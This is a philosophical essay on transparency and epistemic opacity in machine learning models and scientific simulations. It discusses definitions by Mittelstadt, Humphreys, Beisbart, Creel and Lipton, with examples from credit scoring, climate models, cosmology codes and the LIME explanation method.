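# Transparency as knowability: what a system must reveal to be answerable to questions

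## What it means for a system to be transparent

On one view, a computer system is transparent to the degree that someone can learn the answers to relevant questions about it. A system that lacks transparency is opaque, meaning that it is hard to know or understand. Philosophers of science took up the subject because researchers had begun to depend on calculations they could not follow, and lawyers and ethicists did so because employers, lenders and parole boards had begun to rely on software for decisions that change people's lives. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt warns that the field has no broadly agreed boundaries between "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation", and that his own conventions may contradict other people's.

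### Models and their parameters

A model is a description that gives people access to something they cannot easily observe or experiment on directly. Greif stresses in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that scientists leave things out of their models on purpose and keep them simple enough for a human mind to handle. In a computational model, a computer takes in figures, applies a series of steps and returns a result. A lender's credit model, for instance, takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates how likely that applicant is to repay.

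In classical programming, a person writes the steps (say, a rule that refuses anyone whose monthly debts exceed half of monthly income), and anyone who can read the code can work out what it will return. In machine learning, as Walmsley (2020) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, people instead provide the data and the computer comes up with the rules. The programmer starts with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure applies the formula to past loans, compares each estimate with what the borrower did, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Repeating this many times produces a learned model.

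In the simplest case the formula is a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the applicant's figures, and b and the w's are the parameters. A reader can interpret each parameter separately. If the parameter attached to debt is −0.3, each extra unit of debt lowers the score by 0.3, whatever the other figures are. A neural network, which may have millions of parameters, stacks layers of such sums with a non-linear step between them, so the effect of any one parameter depends on many others.

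Walmsley concludes that hand-written programs can in principle be transparent, whereas the developers of a learned model can quickly stop understanding how it works, because its rules track patterns nobody had noticed. This contrast is fair for a page of lending rules, but less obviously so for a hand-written program of a million lines, which no single person may ever have read in full.

### Disclosure, interpretability and explanation

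Disclosure means handing over information about a system, whether or not anyone can use it. Writers often equate it with transparency. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), for example, takes transparency to be primarily the disclosure of a system's technical properties, then interprets this to mean that each component allows an intuitive and comprehensible explanation. But a company could disclose technical properties by posting a file of parameters online, even if the system's components allowed no such explanation.

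Disclosure matters, and there is too little of it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that many companies still do not share even the size and architecture of their models. But an organisation's own disclosures are neither necessary nor sufficient to make it known. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, who write on the ethics of technology, point out that openness is an attitude, which only people and organisations can have, whereas transparency is a state of affairs. Edward Snowden's leaks made American surveillance more transparent even though the agency behind it had been secretive. An organisation can also share its documents openly and still not inform its audience, if they cannot understand what they receive.

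Interpretability usually refers to a property of the model itself. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) defines it as a passive property, the extent to which people can directly understand a model's structure and parameters without auxiliary tools. A small decision tree, which is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, is highly interpretable in this sense. Mittelstadt reports a stricter standard, under which a person must be able to understand the full set of causes of a given output. Only fairly simple models come close to meeting it. The definition can also depend on who is trying to understand the model. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes to define transparency by what people without a technical background can understand, and interpretability by what experts in the relevant domain can understand. Under these definitions, a credit model that only bankers could follow would be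 interpretable but not transparent.

An explanation is an answer to a why or how question, given to someone. Many machine learning methods build a simpler model that imitates the outputs of a complicated one, and researchers call this imitation an "explanation" too. Mittelstadt identifies this second use as a source of confusion. Suppose the lender's engineers train a small decision tree to reproduce the verdicts of a neural network. The tree may agree with the network nearly all the time but reach its verdicts in a different way. Mittelstadt advises treating such an approximation as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original. Those statements are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output instead of reading them off the network's own steps. A separate check is needed to establish whether they are also faithful, meaning that they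 correctly report what produced the output.

### Three definitions of transparency

Many definitions treat transparency as a property of the system, which is transparent if its make-up allows people to obtain information about its workings. Walmsley's "functional" transparency, which concerns a system's inner workings, is one example. This view is attractive in practice because, if transparency belongs to the system alone, an assessor can examine the system once and certify it for everybody. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, think much assessment goes wrong by relying on this view. A rejected job candidate who asks for the reason is asking about selection criteria, rival candidates and a recruiter's choice, and no finding about the scoring model alone can answer that question.

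Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for the institutions behind the system, and he sorts the terms by the questions people ask. Interpretability covers how the model functions and how it produced a particular output. Transparency covers how people designed and tested the system and how they govern it. Traceability covers the evidence an investigator would need, such as data sets and records of how developers gathered and labelled them. Walmsley draws a similar line but counts both sides as transparency, using "outward" transparency for a system's relations to its developers, its users and the media. The disagreement seems mostly verbal, but it has consequences, because "transparency" in a regulation could mean a readable model on one usage and a record of testing and oversight on the other.

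Hayes, van de Poel and Steen offer an account wide enough for both. Transparency is always *of* some object X, *for* some audience A and *for the sake of* some purpose P. It obtains when information about X meets four conditions and is thereby sufficient for A to carry out P:

- The information is *available*: it exists. If nobody recorded which version of a model scored an application, no request will produce the answer.
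- It is *accessible*: the audience can get it. When a civil society group asks for the details of a tool that predicts reoffending and the owner declines, the information is available but not accessible. A crucial fact in a footnote that no search turns up is hardly better off.
- It is *understandable* to that audience, which can grasp how its parts connect.
- It is *relevant*: it answers the question that the audience has.

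Their X can be an algorithm, a single decision or a whole organisation. An applicant (A) may want the reason for a credit decision (X) in order to contest it (P), and a short comparison with a successful application may help more than a technical manual. They call transparency *moral* when its purpose is to judge how X supports or conflicts with relevant values. Brännström and colleagues also treat transparency as a relation, but their formal theory of answerability deliberately leaves out whether the recipient can understand the answer.

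If transparency is relative to an audience, a lender could blame every failure on the applicant's poor mathematics, or declare a system transparent because one friendly specialist can follow it. Hayes and his co-authors partly address this problem by requiring, as an objective minimum, that experts at least be able to know the thing in question. Addressing the rest requires people to decide which audience counts, say so openly, and defend their choice.

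Transparency, understood as knowability, is a relation between a system, a question about it, the person who asks, and the access that person has. The person's purpose affects transparency through the question, because what they need to do determines what they need to know.

### The opposite everyday sense

People also call a tool transparent when they stop noticing it, as a practised driver attends to the road and forgets the steering wheel. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart call this transparency-in-use. They contrast it with reflective transparency, which means seeing *into* a device rather than *through* it. Their example is Google Maps. On the road, a driver wants directions that demand almost no attention, and a display that kept showing explanations would be dangerous. At home, the same driver may want to know why the software favours one route and how to change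 that. A designer can provide for both needs at different times.

A system can also be transparent in one sense and not at all in the other. Andrada and colleagues describe Facebook's ranking algorithm as so smooth in use that most people never notice it, while the mechanism that selects the posts remains hidden and hard to adjust. Ease of use is therefore no evidence that people can see into a system, and if anything it removes an occasion to ask how the system works.

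### Knowable by whom, with what access, in how much time

Calling a system knowable leaves open who can know it. Andrada and colleagues allow that an AI system might be fully transparent in principle, even if only to a mind superior to the human one, but add that the ethics of such systems depends on what is transparent in practice. According to Greif, how knowable a system is to a particular person depends partly on what they already know, what they want to find out, what means of access they have, and how much complex information they can process.

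Take a lender whose credit model is a neural network with sixty inputs and two million parameters, and an applicant whom it has refused. (The case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic.)

She asks whether the model's inputs include her postcode. The list of inputs answers this, and a letter could give her the answer in one line. For this question the system is transparent to her, although nobody can follow the network's computation. Whether other inputs act as proxies for the postcode is a separate and much harder question.

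She next asks whether she would have got the loan if her monthly repayments had been two hundred euros lower. A clerk who can submit a changed application can find out within seconds. The clerk needs only black-box access, which is the ability to enter inputs and see outputs. The applicant has no such access, so she cannot answer the question herself.

An auditor wants to know whether a lending model is more likely to refuse a woman who would have repaid than a man who would have. White-box access would also let the auditor inspect the model's parameters, but the auditor would still need records of real applicants and the outcomes of their loans. Even those records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the auditor will need other evidence or an assumption.

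Finally, the applicant asks what in her spending pattern lowers her score. The engineers who built the network can see every parameter and may still be unable to answer. Part of the problem is time, since reading one parameter a second, day and night, would take about twenty-three days. Someone who did this would then know which numbers the model contains but very little about what they do together.

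So there is no single answer to whether the lender's system is transparent, and more access does not always help. The clerk needed less access than the auditor, and the engineers, who had the most, could not answer a question that anyone might ask.

### Where opacity comes from

In a much-cited 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is secrecy, when a company or state conceals how its system works. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between the large-scale, mathematical calculations of machine learning and the way people reason.

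Disclosure can remove secrecy. Rost's clearest example in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method because it was a trade secret, and told judges to use the scores with caution. Yet COMPAS is a statistical model that a reviewer with the right training could assess if the owner disclosed it. The barrier is legal, so a law can remove it. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *The Tyranny of Data?*, likewise treat secrecy as the kind of opacity that legislation for open systems could reduce.

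Disclosure does not give people the skill to understand what is disclosed. A defendant who receives the COMPAS formula, for example, may not know enough statistics to interpret it. Publication still helps the defendant indirectly, because a statistician or journalist can now read the formula and report what it does, but this requires someone with the skill, time and motivation. Even institutions with many specialists have limited capacity. Rost gives the example of the FDA, the American medicines regulator, which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI or machine learning by early 2025. Its staff can review any one of these devices, but reviewing all of them strains their capacity.

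Disclosure helps least with the mismatch. If the lender publishes its network, more people will have the same two million numbers that its engineers already cannot interpret. Greif notes, with reference to Burrell, that mathematical optimisation and human interpretability have conflicting requirements. Training favours whatever parameters reduce the error, and nothing in the ordinary procedure favours parameters that correspond to concepts such as thrift or bad luck. Publication is still useful because it lets outside researchers try their own methods on the network, but the understanding has to come from those methods. The difficulty is also older than today's learned models. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind, had already called a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

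## Why scientists call their simulations opaque

A computer simulation tracks how a system changes over time by solving a model's equations approximately, in small steps. Scientists use this method when they cannot solve the equations exactly. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) uses the example of HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. Its simulated atmosphere and ocean exchange data once per simulated day. In 2000, Gregory and Lowe reported that global average sea level in HadCM3 rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100.

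Philosophers of science call simulations like this one opaque, even though the researchers who run the model have its equations, code and starting values, and the technical skill to work with them. The philosophers disagree about what "opaque" should mean here, and whether anyone could remove the opacity depends partly on the definition.

### Humphreys's definition

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to someone at a given moment if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (those that bear on knowledge). A process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. A proof that a student has not read yet is opaque to her today but may not be next week, whereas study cannot remove essential opacity. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially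 opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

Some philosophers had replied that people could, in principle, do the same calculations without a computer. Humphreys calls this a fantasy. People did work through by hand the first versions of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, but almost all current simulations are far beyond what people can do that way. He does allow that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to the model's equations. The old computation itself would still be as opaque as before, but scientists would no longer need it.

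Beisbart finds two terms in the definition unclear. "Know" could mean knowing that an element exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs were, or that its result is correct. Kathleen Creel, another critic of Humphreys, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, the code and the run. "Elements" is also unclear, because a simulation can be described as a single computation that solves some equations, as a series of computations that each give the state at one time, or as a vast number of additions and multiplications.

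This leads to a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of the model at the end of each simulated year, they seem relevant. But the sea-level run has only 110 of them, and scientists can read them off the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all. But it is doubtful that every addition is relevant, and not knowing any irrelevant ones does not make the simulation opaque.

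Humphreys says in a footnote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. He also compares simulations to proofs, where one reader needs a step that another finds trivial. Beisbart answers that only the people investigating a process have aims. But if each person's aims determined what was relevant, a simulation would become transparent to anyone who took no interest in it. I think the simplest diagnosis is that Humphreys's definition leaves out the question being asked. Once someone says what they want to find out, we can say which elements are relevant.

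### Checking the calculation by hand

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask whether a simulation's calculation is correct. They treat the simulation as a very long argument whose premises are the starting conditions and the model's equations, and whose conclusion is the final state. The elements relevant to their question are the steps of the argument, and knowing them means being able to access and check them.

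Durán and Formanek borrow the idea of checking from Thomas Tymoczko's work on the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer, which checked that each of more than a thousand configurations has a certain property. Tymoczko called a proof *surveyable* if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and this one was not. Durán and Formanek therefore call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification.

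A program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who wrote it in machine code and knows the computer's logic circuits, because that person can justify every step of its execution. HadCM3, by contrast, advances in half-hour steps, so the sea-level run takes about 1.9 million of them. Even at one step a day, which is far faster than anyone could work, checking the run by hand would take one person over five thousand years.

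This version escapes the dilemma because the whole calculation is too long to check however one divides it, but it relies heavily on human limits. Durán and Formanek define a surveyable justification as one of finite length that someone can check in finite time. Every simulation that stops meets that standard if the checker lives long enough, so they add that the time, space and mental capacity must be those of a human. On this definition, the opacity of large simulations is permanent. Durán and Formanek do not think scientists need to remove it. Under their view, computational reliabilism, people can justifiably trust a process they cannot survey if it is reliable.

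Beisbart accepts that people cannot check most simulations by hand, but modellers already know this problem as verification, or establishing that a program solves its equations correctly. They deal with it by running the program on problems whose solutions they know. His main complaint is that the definition is too narrow, because it builds one reason why simulations are hard to know into the meaning of "opacity" and leaves out the others.

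He illustrates this with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of every computation in a run and has checked them all. She knows that a variable *v* exceeds 1 at some step, and that one step earlier *v* exceeded 0.8 and two other variables each exceeded 0.1. But she may still not know that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. The simulation is fully transparent to her by Durán and Formanek's standard, yet she may have little idea why it came out as it did.

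Humphreys's own paper contains a similar point, in a quotation from the physicist Steven Weinberg. Weinberg imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water, and asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in the resulting mountain of tape. The Game of Life also supports Beisbart's view. Anyone can learn its rules in minutes, but it is very hard to understand how they produce the patterns.

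### Knowing why and understanding why

Beisbart therefore starts again from the ordinary sense of the word, in which something opaque is hard to know or understand. He defines an application of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. The method is as opaque as its typical applications. Something must make this knowledge hard to get, because a scientist may lack it only because she never looked. If opacity required the knowledge to be impossible to get, nobody could ever overcome it.

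The relevant question is now why a particular outcome arose, such as the 0.44 metres. Beisbart distinguishes three kinds of explanation:

- A *physical* explanation starts from the hardware and applies the laws of electrical circuits.
- A *computational* explanation follows the algorithm through all its calculations.
- A *representational* explanation stays within the model, and says how the simulated ocean and atmosphere developed from their starting state.

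The physical and computational explanations contain far too much detail for anyone to know, but the representational one is manageable. A scientist needs to know the starting state and the laws that govern the model, which are both in the documentation. The scientist also needs to know that the program solves the equations closely enough, and verification can often give good reason to think it does. Beisbart concludes that it is not too difficult to *know why* sea level rose by 0.44 metres in HadCM3.

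However, this knowledge is only that these equations, with this starting state, give that result. Understanding requires more. Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that someone who understands why an outcome *p* occurred can follow its explanation *q*, put it in their own words, infer *p* from *q*, and give *q* when asked about *p*. They can also do this for similar cases. Given a slightly different *q\**, they can work out the new outcome *p\**, and given a different *p\**, they can say what *q\** would explain it.

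Modellers using HadCM3 have trouble working out what would happen in nearby cases. For example, they may want to know how much sea level would rise if they changed the cloud scheme, the part of the model that describes clouds, or what change in the starting conditions or the clouds would have produced a rise of 0.32 metres instead of 0.44. They cannot solve the equations exactly or carry out the computation in their heads, and following the electrons would be even harder. So they know why the outcome arose but do not understand it, which is enough to make the simulation opaque on Beisbart's definition.

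Climate scientists often answer "what if" questions by changing part of a model, such as the cloud scheme, and running it again. Beisbart still calls such simulations opaque, partly because rerunning them takes so much computing time. He cites a figure of about four hours for one core of a Cell chip to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, a run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. Supercomputers are much faster, but scientists have to share them, and each further "what if" question needs another run.

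Running a simulation more times also does not automatically bring understanding. In 2007, Collins and colleagues varied several parameters of their climate model and found only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean took up heat. They wrote that the next stage would be to understand why. With enough practice, modellers may learn to predict that raising a parameter will increase rainfall, but usually not by how much.

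Beisbart leaves open whether the knower is a scientist alone or a scientist *together with* a computer. If it is the pair, some of what he calls opacity may disappear, because the pair can answer questions that the scientist alone cannot. As with the lender's credit model, it is more useful to state what access and time someone has than to settle on one knower. A researcher can find out what a new cloud scheme does to sea level with 220 spare days on that chip, but not with an afternoon.

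His definition also concerns only average scientists who have built the simulation and are running it for the first time, which excludes veterans who have learned from many runs how it behaves. Using this standard audience makes it possible to compare methods, including simulation and machine learning, but a laboratory that wants to know how well its staff understand its model will need a definition that refers to those particular people.

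### Reducing opacity

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro stays closer to Humphreys's definition but argues that opacity comes in degrees. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and can become less opaque to someone after a year's work. Essential opacity sets a minimum for a person with given abilities, but San Pedro argues that scientists can still reduce opacity, and sometimes eliminate it, by changing the process.

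The example is a simple pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, it obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

No formula made of elementary functions solves this, so San Pedro treats it as a problem for a computer. For small swings, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, they differ by less than 0.2 per cent. Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation with a simple exact solution for a pendulum released at rest from the angle θ₀:

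θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

If the pendulum's string were four times as long, √(g/L) would halve and each swing would take twice as long. A physicist can work out nearby cases like this without running a simulation, so this solution also passes Beisbart's test for understanding.

San Pedro argues that solving a formula falls outside computer simulation only if "simulation" means just the number-crunching. If it also covers choosing a model, simplifying it and displaying the results, then the simplification is part of the simulation. San Pedro takes more seriously the objection that expert knowledge can itself be opaque, in which case simplifying the model only moves the opacity from the computer to the expert.

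My reservation is that the simpler equation works only for small swings. At 1 radian, or 57 degrees, θ is about 19 per cent larger than sin θ, so anyone studying large swings still needs the original equation. HadCM3 has no comparable simplification that would let anyone work out the sea level on paper. San Pedro concedes that scientists usually cannot eliminate the opacity completely for complex systems. Still, the pendulum example shows that not all simulations are necessarily opaque, at least if one accepts the broader sense of the word.

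All these accounts measure opacity against what some person can know or do. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that this misses some cases, because some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from a person's limitations and does not change when those limitations do. If he is right, more training or a cleverer scientist would make no difference in those cases, and the system itself would have to change.

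Suppose a simulation draws random numbers from a noisy electronic component and nobody stores them. Afterwards, no reader of the code, however intelligent, could reconstruct why this run differed from the last one. Storing the numbers would fix this. One could still argue that an observer with perfect senses would have caught the numbers as they appeared, so the opacity is due to the limits of human senses. The dispute then depends on how powerful an observer one is willing to imagine. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke (2019) distinguish "fundamental" opacity, which they define by reference to agents in general, from contingent kinds, and ask whether and how people could overcome the contingent ones.

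### Bad software or hard problems

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames opacity on the people who write the software. He argues that large programs need not be opaque if their designers divide them into manageable components with clear boundaries. Developers then don't have to check every possible path through the program, because the structure helps them find and correct errors. Programmers who take shortcuts early on to get something working build up what software engineers call technical debt, which leads to errors and maintenance work later.

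Newman supports this with a 2011 study of a large, long-lived software system. Defects that spanned more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to fix as those within a single component, and were 6 to 8 times more likely to survive from one release to the next. This is decent evidence that tangled code is hard to repair, but the study covers only one system, and some defects may span components because the underlying problem is harder.

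Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the details of each component so that people working on other components can use it without thinking about how it works inside. I think Newman's remedy also mostly addresses errors. If engineers rewrote HadCM3 with perfect boundaries between components and no bugs, its users could trust the 0.44 metres more, but they would still struggle to say what would have made it 0.32.

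Newman's main target is Humphreys, who takes essential opacity as a reason to treat computers as an epistemic authority superior to humans. But Newman also disputes an argument about climate models. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, claim that complex simulations are subject to a form of *confirmation holism*, in which comparing a model with data tests the model as a whole and does not show which part is at fault. They say this makes "analytic understanding" of climate models extremely difficult or even impossible. According to O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, scientists have analytic understanding when they can identify how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole.

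Lenhard and Winsberg give three reasons for thinking that climate simulations are opaque to scientists. First, the sub-models for the atmosphere, the ocean, the clouds and so on interact continually during a run, and developers build each new one to work with those already in place. Second, developers use *kludges*, inelegant fixes that improve the model's performance at the time but have no principled justification. Third, later parts of the model come to depend on earlier ones, including kludges, so the earlier parts become hard to change.

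Suppose a cloud scheme reflects too much sunlight, and a modeller compensates by adjusting the model near the ground until its temperatures look right. Years later, a colleague installs a better cloud scheme and the model's results get worse. The colleague can't tell from the output that the new cloud scheme is fine and the old adjustment is causing the errors.

Newman thinks established engineering practice could prevent this, but Lenhard (2016) argues in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* that the boundaries between components break down for systematic reasons. Modellers replace processes that are too small for the model's grid with simplified formulas, adjust parameters until the results fit, and use kludges, and he says they cannot entirely avoid doing so. He seems right about the grid, at least, because a cloud can be smaller than a grid cell and tidier code does not change that.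 Newman's case is stronger for undocumented kludges.

O'Loughlin thinks Lenhard and Winsberg are too pessimistic. Their argument relies on projects that compare many climate models. Scientists had hoped to use these projects to trace differences in performance to particular sub-models, but largely had to postpone this. O'Loughlin points out that the scientists did track down some errors, as Lenhard and Winsberg admit. He also suspects that the difficulty comes less from the complexity of each model than from comparing dozens of models from different institutions, with the knowledge of each one spread over many experts.

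O'Loughlin describes a case with a single model. Scientists at the American National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model's surface temperatures were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the parts that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols (small particles in the air). A holist could reply that this doesn't establish how much of the error comes from the clouds and how much from their interaction with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin notes that one could say this about any diagnosis, and then Lenhard and Winsberg would have no reason to look at evidence from climate science, as they do.

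I think the case is evidence against "impossible" but is compatible with "extremely difficult". The scientists found the source of the error by asking what would happen if they changed one thing or another, and they needed a computer and nearly 300 runs to get the answers.

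## Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

The climate scientists who ran their model nearly 300 times wanted to find the part that caused an error. A colleague might instead ask which equations the model solves, or why one run crashed overnight. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that such questions call for different kinds of knowledge, and that scientists can often get one kind when they cannot get them all. She distinguishes three forms of transparency:

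- *Algorithm-level transparency* is knowledge of the rule a program follows. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, and many different programs can carry out the same one.
- *Code-level transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. Being able to read the code is not enough, because a person must also understand how its parts bring about the result.
- *Run-level transparency* is knowledge of what happened in one execution, on particular hardware and with particular data.

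She calls them functional, structural and run transparency. She sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of training, because she is interested in the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access.

People can lack algorithm-level transparency even when they built the system. In genetic programming, a computer starts with a large pool of small programs, then repeatedly tests them on a task and recombines and randomly changes the best ones. The engineers wrote this procedure and know it completely, but the resulting program may be too long and strange for them to say what rule it follows. Creel points out that machine learning always involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the computer learns, and the lender's engineers know only the first.

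### Two cosmology programs

CLASS and CAMB are programs that calculate what astronomers should observe if a given theory of the universe is right. They solve the same physical equations, but CLASS is written in C and CAMB mostly in Fortran. According to Creel, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, compared the two programs' results and found coding errors previously unknown to cosmologists.

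The survey's own account differs slightly. The team built two complete analysis programs, CosmoSIS, which calls CAMB, and CosmoLike, which calls CLASS (Krause, Eifler and colleagues 2017, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*). To track down disagreements, the team compared intermediate results such as distances, and varied 27 parameters one at a time. The first rounds exposed coding errors, and later rounds exposed numerical inaccuracies. The team reports shortcomings in both analysis programs, but does not trace the coding errors to CLASS or CAMB. Creel's main point still holds, because the scientists knew the equations and had access to the code, but missed the mistakes until a second program gave different answers.

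In *The Cosmic Linear Anisotropy Solving System (CLASS) III*, Lesgourgues (2011) compared CLASS and CAMB directly. With CAMB's precision settings already high, its predictions for the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe) differed from those of CLASS by about 0.7 per cent at the largest angular scales. Raising the settings further made no difference. He then found that some numbers fixed in CAMB's code limited its accuracy. He changed two of them, including the number of points at which CAMB sampled the early universe's thermal history, which he raised from 10,000 to 100,000. After he also raised the ordinary settings again, the programs agreed to about 0.01 per cent. Someone who knew only CAMB's equations and official settings would have had no reason to suspect that these fixed numbers limited its accuracy.

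A comparison can only expose errors that the two programs do not share. Both used essentially the same module to calculate how the first atoms formed, so a mistake in that module would not have made their results differ. *Fast and accurate CMB computations in non-flat FLRW universes* (2013), which repeated the comparison with a later version of CLASS, makes the same exception for the shared equations and modules. Agreement between the programs is therefore good evidence that each one solves its equations correctly, but little evidence that the equations are right.

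### Cosmic rays and arrest records

Correct equations in correct code can still give a wrong result. Creel describes telescopes that balloons carry high into the atmosphere, where cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip bits, the ones and zeros that store a computer's data. If a computer stores the number 5 as 00000101, flipping the first digit turns it into 133. Nobody could discover this by reading the code, because the flip doesn't change the code. Engineers use circuits that resist flips, or that detect and repair them.

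They can also keep duplicate records. *BOOMERANG*, which describes a balloon telescope of that name, calls cosmic rays above the Antarctic a concern for digital electronics. During the telescope's 259-hour flight, each of its two data-storage computers restarted twice. Whatever the cause, the restarts came at different times, so the team could combine the two records into one without gaps. If there had been only one computer, even experts could not have recovered the data it missed.

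Creel's other example of a run-level problem concerns input data. Some courts use software that predicts reoffending partly from the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect this, but neither the formula nor the code will show it. Calling this a run-level problem stretches the idea of a run, however. Even a perfect log of how the software scored a defendant would not show the bias, because it comes from arrests made before the software ran.

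### Following every step

Someone can also have a complete record of a run without knowing the rule. Suppose a very small neural network checks joint loan applications. It has one input for each partner, which is 1 if that partner has signed and 0 otherwise. Unit A outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs is above 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5. The network flags the application if A − B is above 0.5.

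One form has only the first partner's signature. The sum is 1, so A gives 1, B gives 0, and the network flags the form. A log of these values fits several rules. The network might flag forms that the first partner has signed, forms with at least one signature, or forms with exactly one. Trying the other three possible forms shows that the network flags only forms with exactly one signature.

This approach soon becomes impractical. If each of the sixty inputs to the lender's credit model were a simple yes or no, there would be about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible applications, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need over 36 years. The engineers would then have a list of verdicts but no rule that anyone could state. Creel makes a similar point about networks that classify images. With the weights and an image, people could trace every neuron's response and predict the label,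 but they still would not know why the network gets the label right or how much each neuron contributed.

She therefore rejects step-by-step tracing as the standard for transparency. Humphreys had earlier suggested that slowing a computation down enough for a human to examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that the obstacle is length, as it was for anyone checking HadCM3 by hand, and not speed, since people can read the logs afterwards. Even with unlimited time, someone who traces one path may learn little about the rest of the program. For example, if a program responds to a bad input by printing an error message, anyone can follow that path, but this does not make the program transparent.

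To know that they had traced every path, people would need a map of the program's parts and how they interact, which is code-level transparency. The neural network is arguably a stronger case against tracing than the error message. In a simple network every weight takes part in every calculation, so a single trace covers them all, but the rule the network follows may still be unknown.

Creel claims that each form of transparency can occur without the others. Her cases mostly support this. The cosmologists knew the algorithm but not all of what the code did, the telescope engineers could know both and still miss a flipped bit, and someone who traces a network knows the run but not the learned rule. But full code-level transparency seems to require knowing the algorithm, since she defines it as knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Her argument here is that breaking a program into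 its functions does not always reveal the algorithm, but she counts such a breakdown as only partial code-level transparency.

### Working through a model in reasonable time

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. By this standard, no type of model is automatically transparent, and a weighted sum with thousands of terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

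Creel thinks the time limit improves on Humphreys but leaves the main problem, since someone can work from one input to one output without understanding the model. A full decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions contains more than a million questions, but an applicant answers only twenty of them. Lipton had noticed this too, and separates simulatability based on the size of the whole model from simulatability based on the work needed for one prediction. Creel's objection defeats the second version but not the first, which only small models can meet.

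Lipton also calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the procedure that trained it, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, arranges these two properties and simulatability as levels, so that any simulatable model also has the other two. Creel's forms of transparency are not levels in this sense. A very small decision tree is as simulatable as a model can be, but it can still lead to the wrong person being refused if a clerk types in the wrong income, and finding that error takes run-level knowledge.

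Researchers still use Lipton's standard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) aims to make its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. Fewer people have measured whether readers can simulate a model, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for this. Its survey gave people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and also asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes within an interval. If Creel is right, the second kind of question is the better test, because nobody can answer it by working through a single case.

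### LIME and the model nobody ran

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains one prediction of any model and needs only black-box access. Suppose a medical model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME describes the patient in simple terms, such as whether each symptom is present, and makes many altered versions of the patient by randomly removing some of these features. It gets the model's prediction for each version, and then fits a weighted sum with only a few terms to those predictions. The fit minimises

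Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the original model, g is the simple sum, z is an altered patient and z′ is that patient's simple description. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes a version count for less the greater its distance D from the real patient, and σ sets how quickly this happens. In the flu example, the result is a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

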